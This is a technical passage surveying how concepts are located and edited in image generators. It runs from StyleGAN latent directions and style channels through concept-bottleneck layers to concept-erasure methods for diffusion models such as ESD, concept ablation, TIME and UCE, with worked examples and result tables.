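Projection failed in one of the internal spaces of StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts z into an intermediate vector w and then feeds w to every layer. The age and glasses directions in this space are almost orthogonal, so projection subtracts almost nothing. Moving along the age direction still put glasses on people, which shows that two nearly orthogonal directions can both carry the same concept. According to Shen and colleagues, StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses, alongside a separate direction for glasses alone.

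A successful edit also doesn't show where the generator represents glasses, because changing z changes the values in every layer. The experiment shows that moving z in one direction is enough to change the attribute, but some other part of the network still has to draw the frames.

### Single style channels

Attributes are easier to separate in the style parameters that StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, computes from w. Each parameter controls how strongly one channel's map varies. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, count 9,088 of them in a generator of 1024 × 1024 faces. Of these, 3,040 affect only colour, and their effects are not confined to one region. Each of the other 6,048 belongs to a single unit, so changing one is closer to what Bau and colleagues did than to moving the whole latent vector.

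To find the channels for grey hair, Wu and colleagues need only 10 to 30 pictures of grey-haired people, where InterFaceGAN used about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without. For each example, they express each channel's value as a number of standard deviations from that channel's average over all generated faces. They then rank channel u by

$$\theta_u=\frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

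where μᵉ is the mean of these values over the examples and σᵉ is their standard deviation. Suppose one channel has the values 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 in three grey-haired faces, and another has 3, 0 and 3. Both have a mean of 2. But the standard deviations are 0.33 and 1.41, so the scores are about 6 and 1.4. The steadier channel is the better candidate, since all three people have grey hair.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 examples for each of 26 CelebA attributes and checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye. For 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of them the top-ranked channel did. With only 20 examples, a working channel ranked among the top five more than 92% of the time for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, when the search covered only channels active in the relevant part of the face.

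The search based on attribute labels failed for ten attributes. No single channel made people young, but separate channels controlled wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all of which correlate with age. The label "young" therefore corresponds to several controls in this generator. The search also missed arched and bushy eyebrows, but Wu and colleagues found a channel for each with another method, which looks for channels that affect only one region of the picture. So a generator may have a channel for a concept even when a search that starts from labels doesn't find one.

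To compare how entangled StyleGAN2's spaces are, they trained models to predict 31 attributes from each space. They report two scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement measures how close each dimension comes to capturing only one attribute, and completeness measures how close each attribute comes to depending on only one dimension.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
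| Random input z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

"StyleSpace Analysis" introduced a measure called attribute dependency, which is the average change in other attributes' classifier scores, in standard deviations, when an edit changes the target attribute's score by a fixed amount. For grey hair, lipstick and gender, editing style channels produced lower attribute dependency than InterFaceGAN at every strength of edit. The style channels also did better than GANSpace, which finds the main directions of variation without labels and leaves people to work out what each one does. InterFaceGAN's grey hair edits also added wrinkles, and its lipstick edits sometimes made the face look like a different person.

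An average over many attributes can be small even when an edit has a serious side effect. If a grey-hair edit shifts age by 0.9 standard deviations and glasses by 0.6, and leaves 28 other attributes unchanged, the average change is only 0.05. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the largest change, and the style channels again did best on this measure.

The classifiers used to measure the edits are also entangled, which is a harder problem. The lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, and the grey-hair classifier grey hair on a woman. Wu and colleagues use the change in a classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no output, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. The comparison also covers only three attributes, chosen because all three methods could find them.

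### Training a generator with a slot for each concept

A search can find only the controls that the generator happened to learn. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) instead train the generator with a layer in which each labelled concept has its own slot. They adapted this from classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a class.

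A picture contains far more than anyone has labelled, so the layer also needs room for everything else. With k labelled concepts it has k slots and one unlabelled part. Each slot holds a vector. From the values h that reach the layer, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, wᵢ⁺, and another for its absence, wᵢ⁻. It also predicts the probability ĉᵢ that the concept is present, and mixes the two vectors accordingly:

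$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^{+}+(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^{-}$$

The later layers draw the image from all k slots and the unlabelled part, w_{k+1}. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{con}}+\beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The task loss is the generator's usual training loss, such as a GAN or diffusion loss. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between each ĉᵢ and its label. For a smiling face, predicting 0.9 for "smile" gives a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and predicting 0.2 gives 1.61. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine between the unlabelled part and each slot. It is meant to prevent the unlabelled part from holding a second copy of the labelled concepts.

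To remove a smile, the user sets ĉ for the smile slot to 0. For example, if w⁺ = (2, 0), w⁻ = (0, 1) and ĉ = 0.9, the slot holds (1.8, 0.1), and setting ĉ to 0 changes it to (0, 1). The other slots and the unlabelled part keep their values.

Ismail and colleagues tested the opposite operation, turning a concept on. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated images in which a classifier did not find it, set the slot, and counted how often the classifier found it afterwards. With eight CelebA attributes, their GAN succeeded in 25.6% of cases. ACGAN, a GAN that takes the labels as an extra input, managed 9.2%. The results for individual attributes vary widely:

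| Concept turned on | ACGAN | GAN with concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 9.3% | 53.7% |
| Wavy hair | 8.4% | 30.5% |
| Smiling | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| High cheekbones | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| Mouth open | 13.5% | 8.2% |

With all 40 attributes, the GAN with a concept layer still reached 23.1%, while ACGAN fell to 1.2%. The diffusion version reached 13.8% on the eight attributes, about twice the rate of the usual guidance methods. These are clear improvements, but setting the slot in the GAN still fails about three times out of four. The test also does not count changes to other attributes, so it does not measure selectivity.

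Ismail and colleagues separately checked a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator. They set the slots for "male" and "smiling" in 50 samples, compared the pictures with the settings by eye, and found an 87% match. Measured with a classifier, the success rates for turning on the same two concepts were only 14% and 19%. Some of the faces checked by eye may already have had the attributes they were set to, a possibility the main test rules out.

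The success rate fell from 25.6% to 11.0% without the concept loss, to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, and to 16.5% without the unlabelled part. Removing the unlabelled part also raised the FID to 44.1. The full layer barely reduced image quality. StyleGAN2's FID was 9.1 with the layer and 9.0 without it.

The main drawbacks are the need for labels and the training time. The generator has to train with the layer in place, which took 240 GPU-hours for a diffusion model with 155 concepts. The GAN was as steerable with labels for about 20% of the training images as with labels for all of them. But the labels have to be correct, because they determine what each slot represents. When Ismail and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two painters, the slot for Thomas Kinkade produced pictures in the style of Van Gogh.

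### Adding concepts to a finished generator

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) freeze a trained generator's weights and insert a small autoencoder, the CB-AE, inside it. The encoder turns the generator's internal values into concept predictions and an unlabelled remainder, and the decoder turns both back into internal values for the later layers.

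The CB-AE has three training objectives. It should reproduce the original values and image when no concept changes, its concept predictions should match the image's labels, and changing a concept value should change the new image's label accordingly. Ismail and colleagues have no loss for the third objective. They train the slots to predict concepts and rely on the later layers to respond when a concept value changes, which may be why their edits fail so often.

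The concept controller is even simpler because it has no decoder. A small network learns to predict the concepts from the latent vector, and an edit moves the vector in a direction that changes the prediction. This is similar to InterFaceGAN, but with a neural network instead of a flat boundary.

Neither method needs real photographs, because the generator supplies the images and a classifier or CLIP labels them. Kulkarni and colleagues report that their method improves steering by about 25% on average over earlier work and trains 4 to 15 times faster. They copied the figures for Ismail and colleagues' models from the original paper without rerunning them, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain. Their measure of steering also does not account for changes to other concepts.

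Later work has extended these ideas beyond face generators. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses both the concept layer and the concept controller to generate molecules. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026) combines a concept bottleneck with a sparse autoencoder.

EnCoBo goes further and drops the unlabelled part. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, the first version of the work, argue that the unlabelled part undermines interpretability, because nobody can tell what passes through it. They train a network that gives a latent vector v a separate energy e for each concept, using labels from a classifier. To generate an image, they start from noise and move v step by step towards a lower weighted sum of energies:

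$$E(v)=\sum_{k} w_k\, e(v,c_k)$$

A concept that should be present has a weight of 1, and one that should be absent has a weight of −0.001. Because the negative weight is a thousand times smaller in magnitude, removing a concept mostly means leaving its energy out of the sum, with only a very slight push against the concept.

On eight concepts and 5,000 generated faces, the labels matched the intended concepts 75.70% of the time, compared with 74.38% for the CB-AE. The FIDs were almost identical (9.74 and 9.77). These percentages are averages over all eight concepts, so they can't be compared with the 25.6% reported by Ismail and colleagues, who counted only concepts that were missing beforehand. *CoCo-Bot* gives no success rate for single edits and no training time. The revised version, *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), adds a dataset of birds and again reports better control than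 earlier concept layers.

### Information that bypasses its slot

Ismail and colleagues describe their layer as intrinsically interpretable. This is true only if the smile slot contains the information about smiles and nothing else, and no other part of the generator contains that information. Failures of this kind are called leakage, which Ismail and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on concept labels, though most of the evidence they collect comes from classifiers. In one experiment, researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and the models still gave a value for it. A slot can apparently take its value from whatever usually accompanies the concept.

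Sinha and Zhang define leakage as extra information in the concept values. One suspected cause is that a few named concepts cannot hold all the information the model requires, which is why some designs add an unlabelled part. But when removing a concept, the more serious problem is information about it stored outside its own value, and an unlabelled part is an obvious place for such information.

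The orthogonality loss does not rule out a copy of the concept in the unlabelled part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains the loss as a way to make the unlabelled part encode information distinct from the labelled concepts. But suppose that s is 1 for a smiling face and −1 otherwise, that the smile slot holds (s, 0), and that the unlabelled part holds (0, s). The cosine between them is always zero, so the loss is at its minimum, even though each fully determines s. Setting the slot to (−1, 0) leaves a complete copy of s in the unlabelled part. StyleGAN's age and glasses directions were a real case of the same problem. The loss does help in practice, as the drop from 25.6% to 19.9% without it shows, but low cosines are not evidence that a concept is only in its slot.

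Other slots can hold the information too. Ismail and colleagues apply the orthogonality loss only between the unlabelled part and the slots, and do not require the slots to be independent of each other. Their CelebA concepts include "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth open", and Wu and colleagues found that high cheekbones and smiling go together in generated faces. If a user turns off "smiling" but leaves the other two on, the later layers receive conflicting information and may well produce a faint smile.

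In diffusion models, some information can bypass the concept layer. Ismail and colleagues put the layer after the middle block of a U-Net, but a U-Net also has connections that carry values directly from its early layers to its late ones. With diffusion models, the CB-AE acts only at steps below 400, late in the process, when the image already has much of its structure. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues more generally that a single inserted layer suits one-pass GANs better than many-step diffusion models. It instead denoises along concept channels from the start, and reports better steering than earlier methods on faces and birds.

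EnCoBo has no unlabelled part, and Kim and colleagues report no sign of leakage in their example images. But eight yes-or-no concepts allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the generator can draw far more faces than that. The remaining information must come from the starting noise and from the energies, which the labels only partly constrain. For each concept, the network outputs one number for "present" and one for "absent". The prediction depends only on the difference between them, while the energy also depends on their overall size. For example, the outputs (2, 0) and (5, 3) both predict a smile with probability 0.88, but their energies are 2.13 and 5.13. The network can use this difference in energy to encode the background or the shape of the face, and the concept labels would not reveal it.

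A more direct test for any of these models would be to turn off the smile slot and train a new classifier to predict the original smile from everything else that reaches the later layers. If the classifier succeeds, information about the smile has survived outside its slot. To find out whether the generator uses that information, a researcher would also have to change those other values and see whether the remaining smiles disappear.

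## Retraining a diffusion model to avoid a named concept

A concept layer needs labelled pictures, but a text-to-image model already responds to the names of thousands of concepts. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) uses these responses to remove a concept given only its name. The method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), retrains the model to steer away from whatever the name normally adds to a picture. It needs no training images because the original model supplies the training signal. The alternative, filtering the training data and training again from scratch, took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

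### Dividing out the concept

ESD starts from a formula for what the retrained model should generate. If θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, x for an image and c for the concept, the target is

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here P_θ*(x) is how likely the original model is to generate x, P_θ*(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept, and η is the strength of the removal. Suppose the concept is "car" and the original model is equally likely to generate two street scenes. One shows a car with probability 0.9, and the other, an empty street, with probability 0.01. The empty street becomes 0.9/0.01 = 90 times as likely as the scene with the car at strength 1, and 90² = 8,100 times as likely at strength 2.

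The formula also favours some pictures without cars over others. Compared with the original model, it makes an empty street at 0.01 five times more likely relative to a bicycle at 0.05. A model trained without pictures of cars would not have this bias against bicycles. ESD's target therefore differs from a model that never learned the concept, and some side effects come from the target itself.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole image. But a diffusion model needs only the score, which is the gradient of the log probability and gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Bayes' rule turns P(c|x) into P(x|c)P(c)/P(x), and P(c) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image. This leaves

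$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\big(\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

By a result called Tweedie's formula, the score at a given noise level is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative constant. The constant is the same in every term, so it cancels, and the same combination holds for the noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

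where x_t is the noisy latent at step t. The bracket is the difference that classifier-free guidance uses to strengthen a prompt, but here it has a minus sign. For one number in the latent, the original model might predict 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "car". The word adds 0.30, so at strength 1 the new target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. At strength 3 it is −0.70.

Guidance then amplifies the avoidance when the model generates a picture. With w = 2, the original model's guided prediction is 3 × 0.50 − 2 × 0.20 = 1.10. The retrained model's is 3 × (−0.10) − 2 × 0.20 = −0.70, if retraining has left the prediction without a prompt at 0.20.

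Gandikota and colleagues multiplied the bracketed difference by ten at one early step and decoded it into pixels to see what it contained. The resulting images showed patterns typical of each concept or style. This is only a visual check, but it suggests that the difference carries the concept.

Training uses two copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4, one frozen and one that changes. Each update has four steps:

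1. The changing copy, with the prompt "car", partly denoises a random latent to produce x_t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x_t twice, with the prompt and without it.
3. The formula combines these two predictions into the target.
4. The changing copy predicts the noise in x_t with the prompt, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference from the target.

Gandikota and colleagues make 1,000 such updates, each using one latent. The frozen copy is necessary because without it, the method would reverse its own changes. Once the changing copy predicted −0.10, a target based on its own predictions would be 0.20 − (−0.10 − 0.20) = 0.50, its original prediction.

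### The name and the look of a concept

This loss applies only to the prompt "car". The effect on other prompts depends on which weights the training changes, and Gandikota and colleagues compare two choices. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u trains the other layers of the U-Net.

They chose this split after comparing two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The self-attention layers, which relate positions in the image to each other, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. The cross-attention layers contributed only when the prompt contained the word.

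The two versions differ in the same way when they erase "Van Gogh". ESD-x removes his style when the prompt names him and has little visible effect on other artists. ESD-u removes aspects of his style more widely and damages many other styles. That breadth is a drawback when erasing a named artist's style but an advantage when erasing nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. ESD-x still changes unrelated styles to some extent. On a measure of perceptual distance, using it to erase Van Gogh changed pictures in his style by 0.35 and pictures in unrelated styles by 0.23.

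These results suggest that the cross-attention layers connect the name to a look, while the other layers hold the look itself, in a form that several painters share. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) note in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* that erasure methods generally assume concepts are at least partly separate inside the model. The damage from ESD-u indicates that this separation is far from complete for painting styles.

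However, retraining is weaker evidence than ablation of where a style is represented. Gradient descent changes whichever weights are being trained, and it may meet the training objective without changing the part of the model that originally represented the style. The layers that ESD-u trains also contain far more weights than the cross-attention layers, so the wider damage may come partly from the larger change.

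Better evidence comes from prompts that call for the same look by another name. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion to draw an ordinary painting when the prompt asks for a Van Gogh, but the prompt "starry night painting" still produced *The Starry Night*. Conversely, when Gandikota and colleagues erased only *The Starry Night*, using the painting itself to make the noisy latents, the model could still produce images in Van Gogh's style.

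Retraining a model to avoid a name can also affect misspellings of the name and phrases with a similar meaning. Kumari and colleagues found that when they retrained only the text embedding of a name, slight misspellings still produced the concept, but retraining cross-attention removed it for the misspellings too. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each in a separate model. When asked for the "Eiffel Tower" by name, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the retrained models drew it in 38 on average. Erasing a description therefore reduced how often the models drew the tower from its name, but only by about half.

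According to *VisualErase* (2026), robust erasure has to remove the visual route to a concept as well as its textual triggers. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports that ESD-x in particular leaves traces that other inputs can recover.

### Erasing ten kinds of object

Gandikota and colleagues use ESD-u for objects because an object should disappear whatever the prompt calls it. They trained ten models at strength 1, each to erase one class from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Each model generated 500 pictures per class from prompts of the form "an image of a [class name]", and a standard ImageNet classifier labelled them. The table shows the percentage of pictures of each erased class that the classifier recognised before and after erasure, and the drop in its accuracy on the other nine classes, in percentage points.

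| Erased class | Recognised before (%) | Recognised after (%) | Fall for the other nine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Chain saw | 66.0 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| English springer (a dog) | 92.5 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| Gas pump | 75.4 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| Tench (a fish) | 78.4 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 25.9 |
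| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 7.1 |
| Average | 78.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 |

Most of the classes nearly vanish when erased, but the classifier's accuracy on the other nine falls by 15 percentage points on average. It falls by 26 points when either the French horn or the garbage truck is erased. Thorough removal doesn't always do this much damage, since golf balls disappear almost as completely as French horns, with a drop of only 10.5 points for the other classes. The result for cassette players means little, because the classifier recognised only 15.6% of them before erasure.

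ESD's main failure is with churches. In the example pictures, the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew churches, and it removed the ribs of parachutes but left some parachutes in place. One possible reason is that removing a cross makes a picture less likely to count as a church, which moves the model partway to the target distribution even though the rest of the building stays. If so, ESD is better at finding what distinguishes a concept than at finding everything that belongs to it.

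Increasing the erasure strength, η, removes more of the target concept but also makes the model less accurate on other objects. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by testing models with nudity erased on the same ten object classes. Raising η from 1 to 3 and then to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 88% and 92%, while the loss in accuracy on objects grew from 7% to 14% and 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) finds a similar trade-off after applying negative guidance to autoregressive image generators, which produce an image piece by piece instead of denoising it.

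### Replacing a concept with an anchor

ESD specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. In UnlearnCanvas, its erased objects often gave way to pictures of nothing identifiable. Concept ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, makes the replacement explicit. The user supplies an anchor concept, usually a broader category, and the model learns to respond to the erased name as it responds to the anchor. Grumpy Cat becomes a cat, Snoopy a dog, Nemo a fish and R2D2 a robot. ("Ablation" here means retraining weights, not setting units to zero.)

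Kumari and colleagues first tried simply making the model worse at denoising pictures of the target. Longer training produced noisy images and damaged similar concepts, such as the robot BB8 when the target was R2D2. They then set out to make the distribution of images for "Grumpy Cat" match the one for "cat", measuring the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each denoising step, both distributions are normal with the same fixed variance, and their means depend linearly on the predicted noise. Matching the distributions therefore reduces to matching the noise predictions:

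$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,a,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|\Big]$$

where a is the anchor, c is the concept to remove, and w_t is a weight for each step. Suppose that the original model predicts 0.20 without a prompt, 0.50 for "Grumpy Cat" and 0.45 for "cat". Concept ablation moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" from 0.50 to 0.45. ESD at strength 1 would move it to −0.10, which is twelve times as far. At strength 0, ESD's target would be 0.20, the same as using an empty prompt as the anchor.

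To train the model, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions and added noise to the pictures. To save time and memory, they kept no frozen copy of the original network. The network being trained also makes the prediction for "cat", which gradient descent treats as fixed. This works only if the anchor, "cat", stays stable while the target, "Grumpy Cat", changes. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", they also trained on captioned pictures of ordinary cats to protect the anchor. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

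A simpler version labels pictures of random cats "Grumpy Cat" and continues the usual diffusion training. It learned more slowly and did worse on Nemo and R2D2. A third version uses noisy pictures of the target instead of the anchor. It did worse on specific characters, but for some styles it also removed famous paintings that survived the standard method. This fits the distinction between name and look, since this version trains the network on the look itself.

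The anchor determines which parts of the target the retrained model still draws. For the combination "kids with guns", Kumari and colleagues used "kids" as the anchor, and the model then drew children without guns. The pictures' CLIP similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while their similarity to "kids" hardly changed. When the target was a training image that the model had memorised, the anchors were paraphrases of its caption. Across eight such images, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%, and the model produced varied pictures of similar content instead.

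Grumpy Cat also disappeared when the anchor was "British Shorthair" or "Felidae", the cat family. Kumari and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of anchor. But these anchors all refer to cats, so the test covers only a narrow range. They also mention that someone could misuse the method to make the model draw Garfield whenever a user asks for Grumpy Cat.

Later work has found that the choice of anchor also affects neighbouring concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that erasing a concept mostly affects a local region of related concepts, and that using one generic anchor for every target is not the best choice. Its method searches for a suitable mixture of a few concepts for each target. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model choose the target's immediate parent category as the anchor or, if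 there is no clear one, a distinctly different concept of the same kind. In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), the anchor for a MacBook is "laptop" and the anchor for nudity is "dressed person".

All these choices depend on someone's view of what the concept is. Replacing "MacBook" with the anchor "laptop" removes only what distinguishes a MacBook from other laptops, so the screen and keyboard stay. With "table" as the anchor, they would have to go too. Removing the same concept can therefore require quite different changes to the model, and a successful replacement is evidence more about the difference between two named concepts than about either one alone.

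### Choosing the denoising steps for each concept

ESD and concept ablation, the founding methods of this approach, both appeared in March 2023. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) calls the ESD loss a central building block of many later retraining methods. It also notes that most erasure methods were built for the U-Nets of early Stable Diffusion. Newer generators such as Flux use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity from noise towards the image instead of predicting the noise itself. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss that applies negative guidance to these velocities.

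Current methods also treat different concepts and denoising steps differently. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) describes a test that shows why the step matters. The test starts generating an image from a prompt that contains the concept, such as "a cat on a sofa", and switches partway to one without it, such as "a sofa". The later the switch, the more of the cat the image already contains. Repeating the test with different random seeds shows how often a switch at each step still removes the concept, and when the concept becomes hard to remove.

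*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) retrains the model only on diffusion steps from a predefined table for each type of task. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues (2026) choose the steps separately for each concept. They argue that each concept depends on a small set of critical steps, and that earlier methods distort pictures because those methods treat all concepts alike.

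SDErasure finds those steps with a diffusion classifier, which uses the generator itself as a recogniser. Such a classifier generally adds noise to an image and compares how well the network predicts that noise under different prompts. If "church" gives a much better prediction than another prompt at one step but only a slightly better one at a second, the step with the larger difference is the better candidate for retraining.

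At the selected steps, a loss that Miao and colleagues call score rematching trains the model's prediction for the target to match its prediction for an anchor. The same loss can also erase a concept without an anchor, so it covers both of the 2023 approaches. Two further losses protect the early steps and the concepts that should remain. They are necessary because a diffusion model uses the same weights at every step, so training on noisy images from only a few steps can still change its predictions at the others.

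Miao and colleagues report that SDErasure removes the target while lowering the FID from 9.51 to 6.74, a clear gain in image quality. But FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it cannot show whether the steps chosen for retraining are the ones at which the model forms the concept. Testing that would require retraining on an equal number of other steps and comparing how much of the concept remains.

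## Rewriting the weights that connect words to images

ESD and concept ablation find their new weights through many small gradient descent updates. For W_K and W_V, the matrices that turn words into keys and values, a formula can give the best new matrix in one step because both are linear maps. The best-known method of this kind is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota and colleagues. Given a list of concepts to change and a list to preserve, UCE makes the edit in less than a minute. A small example, simple enough to calculate by hand, shows why erasing one concept changes others.

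### Why edit the keys and values

In a cross-attention layer, a token's key determines where in the image the token gets a large weight, and its value determines what it adds there. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edited W_K and W_V because these matrices act only on the text. The queries change at every denoising step as the image takes shape, but the key and value of "roses" stay the same, so a single change to the matrices applies from the first step to the last.

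Their method, TIME, changes what a model assumes when the prompt leaves something open. The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". Let c_i be the embedding of a token in the source prompt and c_i* the embedding of the same token in the destination prompt. The text encoder mixes context into every token, so the vector for "roses" in the destination prompt already carries some information about "blue". TIME uses v_i* = W_old c_i* as the target and finds the matrix W that minimises

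$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W-W_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The first term makes the text for plain roses produce the output of the text for blue roses. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. TIME changes W_K and W_V in this way in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Together these matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds.

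Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as making dogs green, and used CLIP to judge whether each image had the new attribute. The edits raised the share of images with the attribute from 10.5% to 88% for the source prompt ("a dog"), and from 12% to 69% for related prompts such as "a puppy". But for nearby prompts that should not have changed, such as "a cat", the share of correct images fell from 90% to 68%. A larger λ reduces unwanted changes to images of cats, but it also leaves more images of puppies unedited, because the second term penalises every change to the matrix equally, whichever concepts it affects.

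### An edit list and a preserve list

UCE replaces this general penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. If E is the edit list and P the preserve list, the new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

The target v_i* depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues use the old output for a general word such as "art". To erase nudity, they use the old output for an empty prompt. Other targets can balance the genders in pictures of a profession.

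Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and solving for W gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. If they don't, the method adds the coordinate axes of that space to the preserve list. TIME is the special case in which the preserve list contains only those axes, each with weight λ, because the squared changes along all the axes add up to ‖W − W_old‖².

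For a small example, let the embeddings have two dimensions and let W_old be the identity matrix, so that every vector initially maps to itself. The aim is to erase (1, 0) by mapping it to (0, 1), and to preserve (0, 1). The second bracket of the formula is then also the identity, which leaves

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

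This matrix meets both goals exactly, but it also changes concepts that are on neither list. Because W is linear, it maps a neighbouring concept with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) to 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.4). If (1, 0) were Van Gogh and (0, 1) were "art", a painter with a similar embedding would lose his style too.

Adding the neighbour to the preserve list changes the solution to

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.24\\0.68&0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

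| Embedding | Goal | Neighbour not listed | Neighbour on the preserve list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| Preserved concept (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.4, 1.0) |

The neighbour is now exactly halfway between its original vector and the place where the first edit sent it. The erased concept has moved only about two thirds of the way to its target, and (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, has moved as well. No matrix could meet all the goals, because any matrix that meets the first two must send the neighbour to (0, 1.4). The goals conflict because the neighbour's vector overlaps with the erased concept's, with a cosine of 0.8.

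TIME with λ = 1 would also move the neighbour to (0.4, 1.0), but it would move the erased concept only to (0.5, 0.5). The preserve list thus allows more erasure with the same protection of the neighbour. However, UCE moves (0, 1), which TIME would leave in place.

Embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions, so a few unrelated concepts need not conflict this badly. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase each of the ten Imagenette classes separately, without a preserve list. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in only 2.6% of pictures, while its accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. ESD-u did clearly worse on both measures in the same test. UCE also removed most churches, the class on which ESD had failed, though the classifier still recognised a church in 8.4% of pictures. But UCE does not protect other concepts this well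 in every setting, as its poor retention scores on UnlearnCanvas show.

### Erasing hundreds of concepts

Conflicts multiply as the edit list grows. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put all the others on the preserve list. They then measured the quality of images generated from ordinary captions:

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 |
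| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

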